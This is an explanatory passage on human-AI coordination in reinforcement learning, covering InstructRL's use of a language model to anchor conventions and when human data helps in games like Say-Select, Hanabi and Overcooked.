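An agent that reasons up from literal meanings may arrive at conventions that people don't use. A designer can also tell the agent in words which convention to follow. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) does this with InstructRL, a method that uses a language model as the anchor instead of a policy cloned from human data.

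A game called Say-Select illustrates the problem. Five balls are each worth plus or minus 1 point. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Most people would expect Bob to take the ball whose number Alice says, and to quit when she repeats a number.

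Nothing in self-play favors this code over others that score equally well. There are 120 possible codes even counting only those that assign each number to a different ball. If 32 self-play agents each chose one of these at random, the chance that at least one chose the natural code would be less than a quarter.

Hu and Sadigh instead give a language model a written description of the situation and the instruction to select the same number as Alice. They use the model's answers to assign each action a probability. The agent then learns by the same rule as in the second stage of piKL3, with these probabilities in place of the clone's. A language model with about 6 billion parameters couldn't determine when Bob should quit, but the agent could learn this from the reward, so it needed the language model's probabilities only to guide it toward the right convention.

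In Hanabi, a program prompts the language model to check whether each possible action fits the instruction. Different instructions produced agents that played differently but were about equally strong. In Hu and Sadigh's tests with people, participants coordinated significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction.

Telling people the instruction is a form of prior agreement, so this isn't zero-shot coordination. In practice that may not matter much, since people who work together can usually talk first. The method also relies indirectly on human data, because language models learn from text that people wrote. It requires a convention that somebody can put into words, and situations and actions that a program can describe.

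### Where human data still helps

An agent gains less from knowing people's conventions in advance when it can discover them quickly during play. Suppose a person plays ten rounds of the lever game and pulls the same lever every time, and 70% of people choose the fourth. An agent that has trained with partners on all ten levers averages 0.1 points on its first guess, then copies its partner and scores 1 point in each remaining round, for an average total of 9.1. An agent that also knows what people usually choose starts with the fourth lever and averages 9.7 in total.

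Human data adds 0.6 points in total here, however many rounds they play. It raises the average from 0.1 to 0.7 in a single round but hardly changes it over a hundred rounds. Overcooked is often like the longer game, because a cook can see which way a partner is walking and a collision loses only a second or two. This may be why training with varied partners and kitchens works so well there.

An agent has much less chance to experiment in Hanabi. Every hint uses up a token, and three wrong plays end the game. Experienced players may use a hint to point to a card other than the one it touches, and the rules don't determine which one. An agent could train with thousands of artificial partners without seeing that signal. Even an agent that had seen it would have to recognize it before playing the wrong card.

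Training with varied partners also can't teach an agent what people want beyond the game's score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce agents that are poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

A small amount of human data can help an agent that learns most of its skill without it. A new driver could learn which side of the road a group used from twenty observations, because it had already learned to drive through self-play. In Liang and colleagues' study, a small set of human games improved an agent that had learned most of its skill from artificial partners. A few recordings of people following an arbitrary convention can provide information that no amount of self-play would.
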